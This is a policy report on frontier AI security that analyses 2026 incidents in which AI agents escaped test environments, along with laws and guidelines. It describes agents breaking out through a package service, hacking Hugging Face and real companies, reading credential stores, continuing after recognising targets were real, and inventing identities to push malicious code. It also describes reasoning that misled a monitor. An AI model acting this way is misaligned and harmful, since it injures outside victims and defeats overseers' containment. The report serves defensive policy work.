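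A company should not be the only judge of whether a safety researcher broke its secrecy rules. The guideline could entitle anyone dismissed on those grounds to a prompt review by an independent reviewer cleared to see the evidence. The reviewer would need to determine exactly what information the researcher shared, with whom, and whether the rules allowed it. If the dismissal was unjustified, the reviewer should be able to order the company to reinstate or compensate the researcher.

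## Running dangerous-capability tests safely

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide secret information (the flag) on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

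Testers usually switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers in a released model, because a low score with them on might only show that the classifiers work. The company also needs to know what someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards could do with it.

Dangerous-capability tests are themselves hazardous because testers tell a capable model to attack, remove the filters that would stop it, and repeat the exercise thousands of times. Irregular, a testing company, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident. At a rate of one in 10,000, a series of 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of producing at least one incident.

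In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed tests in which models had acted against real companies or people. In OpenAI's own test, the models broke through a boundary. In the tests at Irregular, the boundary was open by mistake. In AISI's testing, AISI had opened the boundary deliberately.

### How models got out of OpenAI's test environment

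OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection to the internet. They could, however, reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could fetch files from outside. Agents, meaning models that work on their own with software tools, found flaws in the service and used it to get out. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
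|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
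| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its announcement described "tens of thousands of automated actions", as Fortune (2026) reports. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, and looking for the answers. They ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6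 Sol also took part.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, including keys and login credentials, from OpenAI's own store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

Many of the agents had been given tasks they may have had no legitimate way to solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding systems during training runs that contributed to the research model, because doing so sometimes earned them rewards.

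OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and a hostile takeover of an internal service in July, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the agents' message board was. The company in effect treated an escape attempt as a software fault, repairing the flaw it had found and restarting the tests two days later.

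Since then OpenAI has removed the package service from its test environment and put high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It stopped using the research model on 25 July and has extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company now knows what to look for, and in June its staff received an alert and let the test continue.

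### Tests with an open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access. All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

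In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted login credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after stating in its reasoning that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

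Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for an independent inquiry by the evaluation group METR. The case was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

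Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It now thinks that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. A guideline therefore can't rely on models to notice that a boundary is missing and stay within the intended limits.

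Irregular's error affected other customers. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that OpenAI models had exploited a real website in the same way. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta made a similar admission on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems.

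Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's three July cases came from three different scenarios that had the open connection in common.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

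The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

### How the clauses would have worked

These incidents suggest six clauses for a guideline. Only physical separation would clearly have kept the models away from outside victims in every case:

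| Clause | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Tests at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation from the internet | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Written division of duties | Little effect | Probably prevented | Possibly prevented |
| Live monitoring with authority to stop | Probably prevented | Shortened, perhaps prevented | Shortened |
| Advance contact with possible victims | Revealed sooner | Little effect | Possibly shortened |
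| Review of past transcripts | Possibly prevented | Revealed; earlier reviews might have prevented later cases | Revealed the full extent |
| Deadlines for notice | Revealed sooner | Revealed sooner | Revealed sooner |

#### Physical separation

The clause should require test machines to have no physical path to the internet or to the developer's other systems. Staff would load the necessary software beforehand. OpenAI blocked direct internet access but left an indirect route through a service that was connected to the internet. Removing that route would have protected Hugging Face. Protecting OpenAI's own secrets would also have required separating the test network from the rest of the company's systems.

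Complete separation is difficult for outside evaluators, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and evaluators reach it over the internet. The rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore allow one connection, to the model, and keep the access keys outside the test environment. But OpenAI's package service was also a permitted connection, so a guideline should require that the link carry only prompts and answers and that the server at the other end be unable to forward requests. For the most dangerous tests, evaluators could bring their tasks to an isolated site where the model already runs.

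Someone also has to check that the separation works. Before each series of runs, staff can try to contact an outside address from the test machine. This would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular in minutes. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision and without internet access. This may uncover unknown flaws, but it can't prove that none remain. OpenAI's agents regained internet access two days after the company rebuilt its package service.

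The clause should cover training as well as testing. OpenAI's agents first used the package service to reach the internet during training, and the research model was trained while that route was open. Even if a developer closes such a route, its model may have learned to look for another.

#### Written division of duties

At Irregular, two companies had different ideas of whether the test had internet access. The written agreement between laboratory and evaluator should cover what staff may discuss, and also specify who sets up the network, who checks it, who watches the runs and who may stop them. It should also record who approved switching off safeguards, which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about in a letter to Meta about its incident. At Irregular, such an agreement would have made someone responsible for checking the connection, though it would not have closed it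 by itself.

The same document should define the scope of the test, and the prompt should include it. AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over statements such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the statement is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction still applies.

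Instructions can make a model much less likely to attack systems outside a test's scope. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside the scope of ExploitGym less than 1% as often when they had the instructions and software used in OpenAI's coding product. Testers can therefore leave the hacking filters off and still tell the model where to stop, but they would need to check that the instructions do not lower the model's score on the intended task.

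Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made going beyond the scope look like the agent's only way to succeed. Confirming this is harder for the most difficult tasks, because a task that no model has solved may be impossible, or it may be useful for distinguishing the next model from the last. Drafters could require whoever wrote the task to supply a worked solution, and require stricter isolation for tasks without one.

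Testers also need to check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one. Irregular had checked but missed a real company with the same name, and someone can register a matching domain after the check. Testers can avoid matching a real domain by using an address ending such as .test, which internet standards reserve so that no such address can belong to a real company.

#### Live monitoring with authority to stop

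OpenAI's June alert shows why monitoring needs a rule for stopping work. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Agents could still do damage in that hour. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Anthropic's newer monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person.

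Restarting a test should also require fresh approval. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July. If someone outside the testing team had been required to approve the restart, they might have asked why agents were attacking the service.

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because normal runs include attacks. If one run in 10,000 went wrong and the monitor falsely flagged 1% of normal runs, staff would face about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Monitoring is easier in a sealed environment, which should have no outside traffic, so any such traffic is a reason to stop the test. AISI could not use this signal because its agents were allowed online.

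The monitor should examine a model's actions with and without its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the reasoning described the harm.

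#### Possible victims, past transcripts and notice

Agents looking for software or answers are likely to try large hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub, so a laboratory can agree on emergency contacts with these services beforehand, without telling them what it is testing. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so direct contact between the security teams might have revealed the connection before 20 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended by then, but OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they read its 956 secrets.

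Contacting the victims at Irregular in advance would have done little for them, because nobody knew that the company with the matching name existed or could have guessed which security company would install the malicious package.

Reviewing past transcripts can prevent further intrusions. The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases dates from April, so if the company had reviewed its January tests by March, it might have found the open connection before any of the three occurred. Anthropic's missed case shows that a review should start from a complete list of test environments, including those run by evaluators, rather than from the transcripts that seem relevant. Laboratories would need to keep transcripts and network logs long enough for such reviews.

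Notification deadlines would have saved days. Anthropic had identified its three cases by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A guideline could require laboratories and evaluators to warn affected organisations within 24 hours of finding credible evidence, even before they know the full extent of the incident. Laboratories and evaluators should tell each other just as quickly, because another customer's models may be in the same faulty environment.

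The duty to report should cover escapes that harm nobody outside the laboratory. OpenAI told the maker of the package service about the flaw on 6 July, but other laboratories could have used a warning that agents were attacking the systems around them. A confidential report to an international incident exchange, if one had existed, could have given them that warning.

### Secure access for outside evaluators

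An evaluator's environment can endanger outsiders, and an evaluator's access can endanger the model. The second danger is the subject of work by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, published with support from Google. They drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of different kinds of access:

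| Access | What the evaluator can do | Risks they rate high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read answers | Finding ways past safeguards |
| Reading internals | Inspect the weights and the model's internal activity | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing internals | Retrain the model or alter its safety controls | Tampering, removal of safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the evaluation |

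The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, but they are still useful for matching access to the test. A hacking test normally requires only querying the model with its filters switched off, whereas someone looking for a hidden backdoor may need to inspect the weights. Evaluators should get only the access their test requires, and that access should end on a fixed date.

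Evaluators can leak a model without any attack. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. It is safer to keep the weights in an enclave and let evaluators run their analysis there. Results need protection too, because a report on a model's dangerous abilities and known weaknesses is useful to an attacker.

Hurel and colleagues published their framework in May 2026, two months before the incidents became public. Its seven risk categories cover people stealing, tampering with or misusing the model, but not the model attacking other people from the evaluator's network. A guideline has to cover both kinds of risk. Testing at the developer's isolated site would reduce both, but it would let the developer watch the evaluators and perhaps learn their test questions. The agreement should therefore give evaluators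 a private workspace at the site and let them keep their own copy of the results.

Investigating an incident requires broader access than an ordinary test does. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks, and either side could block an extension. A guideline could instead let the investigators decide when they have seen enough, within an agreed time limit.

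### Whether isolation makes tests less realistic

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If a sealed test underestimates a model's capabilities, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, which could cause more harm than an incident during testing. AISI allowed internet access in its tests for the same reason and still wants to keep them realistic, but it now requires a specific justification for access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach.

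Internet access can also make a test less accurate. ComplexDiscovery reports that Frontier Security, an American testing firm, gave the Chinese model Kimi access to a short list of sites approved for software maintenance. The list included GitHub, where the model found the answer key and read it instead of solving the task. OpenAI's agents were also looking for answers when they broke into Hugging Face. The break-in showed a great deal about their hacking ability, but a correct answer found there would not have shown whether they could solve the assigned task.

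Testers can recover much of the lost realism by copying tools, documentation and parts of public websites into the sealed environment. They can also simulate other companies and their employees. This costs more than connecting the environment to the internet, and the copies will lack some of what an attacker would find online. Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so developers would have to give evaluators more time or pay for reusable environments.

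A guideline could require sealed tests by default and allow a connected test only when the sealed results don't settle a decision about safeguards. If the sealed test already shows that the model needs the strongest safeguards, a connected test adds risk without changing the decision. For a connected test, the laboratory and the evaluator would record why they need the connection and which sites the model may reach, and a monitor would have to be able to block the model's actions before they take effect.

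## What existing guidelines and laws require

No American law on frontier AI requires a company to disconnect its test machines from the internet, or to warn another business whose systems its models have broken into. Most of the protections described so far exist only as advice or voluntary company promises. An international drafter would still have plenty to work from, because agencies, legislatures and companies have written more than a dozen relevant texts since 2023. These texts differ most in their penalties. A company can ignore the oldest without consequence, but it can be fined 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the EU's AI Act.

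### Advice from security agencies

The guidelines with the widest government backing are also among the weakest, because they are not binding and nobody checks whether companies follow them. Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, led the publication of *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. The United States, Britain and 16 other countries backed it, according to *US Backs First Global Agreement on Safe AI Development* (O'Sullivan, 2023). Its 20 pages cover the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. It recommends that developers track their models and data, watch for users who try to extract confidential information through a model's query interface, and publish digital fingerprints of weight files.

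The agencies wrote the guidelines for anyone who builds an AI system, including a small firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The guidelines therefore don't specify which attackers to defend against or what level of protection is required.

Later texts build on the 2023 guidelines without formally replacing them. In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies in five countries advised organisations to keep model weights in a separate, highly restricted zone or a hardware security module. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned that code into a technical specification and then into a European standard. An assessor can check a company against the standard's numbered requirements, which was hardly possible with the 2023 guidelines. But the standard is a baseline for all AI systems and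 does not describe how to stop an intelligence service.

In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adjusted for one kind of system. It can also specify details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, such as how often to review who has access. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for developers. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the president's order on terminology.

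NIST aimed to publish a first draft of the overlays early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but by January 2026 it had only an annotated outline, for systems that make predictions. The October update lists nothing newer. The overlays will be voluntary, although federal agencies could require them in contracts with AI companies. An international body drafting guidelines may find the format more useful than the content, since many security teams already know the catalogue.

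### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how a company can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirement. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

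Under that chapter, a company first defines which attackers it intends to stop. It must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which roughly matches RAND's OC3 and puts the code's minimum somewhere near SL3. The company need plan for state attackers only if it expects them. An appendix then lists objectives, with examples of how to meet them:

- Keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights.
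- Encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only in temporary memory for legitimate use.
- Review at least every six months which people and programs can access the weights.
- Check the backgrounds of staff who could read or change the weights.
- Run models in sandboxes, closed environments that stop them from copying themselves out.
- Check training data for signs of tampering.

These measures are more concrete than anything in the American laws, and they briefly cover integrity and containment. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, which lets the code keep up with technology but makes it harder to enforce. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

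The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states.

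California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders (Mayer Brown, 2025). Illinois later copied this item word for word. "Unreleased model weights" could mean the weights of models that are not yet on sale, or all weights that the developer has not published. Under the first reading, a company would not have to describe how it protects the models it already sells, including the one that earns most of its money.

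Neither law specifies how good the protection must be. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could write in its framework that it keeps model weights on encrypted servers and reviews access once a year. If it did both, it would comply with that part of the framework, even if a criminal group could easily steal the weights.

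This approach lets the rules improve without new legislation, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer a vague promise, such as "appropriate access controls", to a specific one, such as "two people must approve every access". The company may also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

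The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for the state penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, but California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

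None of the three laws requires companies to vet staff. Their main provisions on employees protect whistleblowers in California and Illinois. In Illinois, people whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents may report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues. The company must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. But the law does not list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so it would not clearly protect a safety researcher who told one about weak monitoring.

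Frameworks in California and Illinois must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement is especially useful to an international body because a new international standard would matter in both states as soon as it appeared, without a treaty. A company could still explain that it had decided not to follow the standard.

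### What the companies have promised

The state laws add importance to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. All three frameworks call for stronger security as models become more capable.

Anthropic described its measures in the most detail. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 standard, the third of its AI safety levels, for Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on data leaving the systems that hold them. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

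Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses the same levels as RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in areas such as hacking or biology, and safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level. It also lists regular security audits by third parties.

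These documents show that two-person approval and limits on outgoing data are practical enough for at least one leading company to adopt. They are weaker evidence of how well the weights are protected today, because each company decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold and whether its defences are adequate. DeepMind's SL4 recommendation also depends on the whole field adopting similar protections, since a rival without them could release an equally dangerous model or have it stolen.

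### Which incidents companies must report

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a spy could copy a frontier model without triggering a report on that ground. Any injury would probably come months later, when the authorities could no longer help to trace the thief or warn other laboratories. The EU code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights,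 within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The American definition also fits escapes from test environments poorly. A 72-hour deadline for OpenAI to report the takeover of its package service would have expired on 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face break-in. But nobody had been injured, and the damage was far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses that make a risk catastrophic under the Illinois law. The only other clause that might apply covers models that use "deceptive techniques" to get around their developer's controls. A lawyer could argue that exploiting a flaw in a package service is hacking rather than deception, or that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

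An international drafter could copy the 72-hour deadline and drop the injury requirement. Reports would also need a way to reach other countries. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The Illinois list is nearly identical, and neither list includes a foreign regulator or an international body.

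California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary should give the first official indication of how many events meet the definition.

### Outside audits from 2028

Illinois's main addition is the outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that supporters of audits tried and failed to get them into the two earlier laws. An earlier version of SB 53, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual audits from 2030.

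Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The law sets out the audit in some detail:

1. The developer hires an auditor with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
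2. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

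The rules on access sensibly address the risk that an auditor might leak what it sees. But the audit checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company with a modest framework could pass every year. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework would stop a capable attacker, or to try to break in, as RAND's outside testers do at SL3.

A public report on security has to leave out anything that would help an attacker, which may include the most important findings. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep the redactions in the copy it gives them. An international guideline would need at least one official body whose staff have security clearances and can read the full version.

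### Washington's voluntary rules

The US federal government has chosen to cooperate with AI developers rather than impose new duties on them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

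The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to impose the restriction that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 30 June. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. Companies may legally decline a voluntary review, but they now know that the government can make a release very difficult.

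Officials presented the testing framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it, but some of its contents emerged. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, though neither term is clearly defined, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Open-weight models appear to be excluded. During the review, models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes this limit to apply to the developer's own staff too. If so, the framework restricts internal use before release, which no other American text does.

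On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. It sets out four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
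2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

These layers address containment more directly than the state laws do. They cover how models behave but include no specific duty to protect weights from theft. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres hold other companies' models, are not signatories.

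The accord originally had no deadlines. The task force that oversees it adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
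| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the board meeting only as an aim.

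### Are secret or voluntary rules good enough?

One argument for the voluntary approach is its speed. The accord came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and its signatories should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

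Voluntary rules also let drafters try out measures that may prove impractical. If a limit on outgoing data makes research impossible, a company can adjust it in a week. But the companies most likely to honour a voluntary rule are those that would have taken precautions anyway, and a signatory that is losing ground to competitors can quietly fall behind on its promises without any penalty under the accord.

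Both advocates of stronger regulation and free-market advocates have criticized the secret testing framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, argued that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge, whose decisions the public can see and question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than what the previous administration attempted. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will come to prefer models with an unofficial government seal of approval.

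Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) supports part of Thierer's argument. It points out that the June order is voluntary in form but creates substantial machinery, including NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A later administration could make the existing review compulsory without having to create a new one.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of the framework secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on the answers, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. The administration has not said whether these are its reasons. They justify hiding the test questions, but not the duties, the coverage rules or the grounds for a decision. Banks, for example, know what their supervisors require without seeing every test in advance.

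Secrecy is a particular problem for international work because other governments can't adopt a rule they haven't read or tell whether American companies follow it. An intergovernmental body could publish the requirements and keep the tests in a restricted annex.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Weights | Staff | Test environments | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
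| NCSC-led guidelines | General advice, file fingerprints | Security awareness | No isolation rule | Have a response plan | None |
| NIST overlays | Controls for developers planned | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | None |
| EU code | Register of copies, encryption, access reviews | Background checks, insider training | Sandboxes | 5 days for serious breaches, including weight theft | Independent model evaluations, with exceptions |
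| California SB 53 | Describe and follow own practices | Whistleblower protection | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework | No vetting rule | None | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Describe and follow own practices | Whistleblower protection | None | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Every year from 2028 |
| Company frameworks | Protection rises with capability | Limits on access | Company's own rules | Company's own rules | Promised by OpenAI |
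| Federal testing framework | Reportedly secure storage during review | Reportedly limited access | Unpublished | Unpublished | Voluntary government review |
| White House Accord | No specific duty | Internal safety team | Controls against unintended access | No deadline | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The texts agree most on process, saying that companies should write down how they manage risks, make someone responsible for managing them, and have a plan for incidents. Outside scrutiny is gaining support, since Illinois, the EU code and the accord all include some form of it. The texts agree much less on how strong the protection must be. The EU code comes closest to a common minimum, but even it lets companies choose some of the attackers they plan for.

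Most measures beyond SL3 are missing from the binding rules, or appear only as examples:

| Measure | Where it comes from | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit on data leaving the weight store | SL4 | Output limits as an example in the EU code; a bandwidth limit at Anthropic |
| Encryption of weights in memory during use | SL4 | Confidential computing as an example in the EU code |
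| Four or eight independent layers of security | SL4 and SL5 | None |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Disclosure of owners in Illinois |
| Network with no outside connection | SL5 | None |
| Shielded rooms and weight enclaves | SL5 draft | Advice from the NSA and its partners to isolate stored weights |
| Repeated vetting with interviews | SL5 draft | Background checks in the EU code |
| Compartments for algorithmic insights | ISL3 and above | None |

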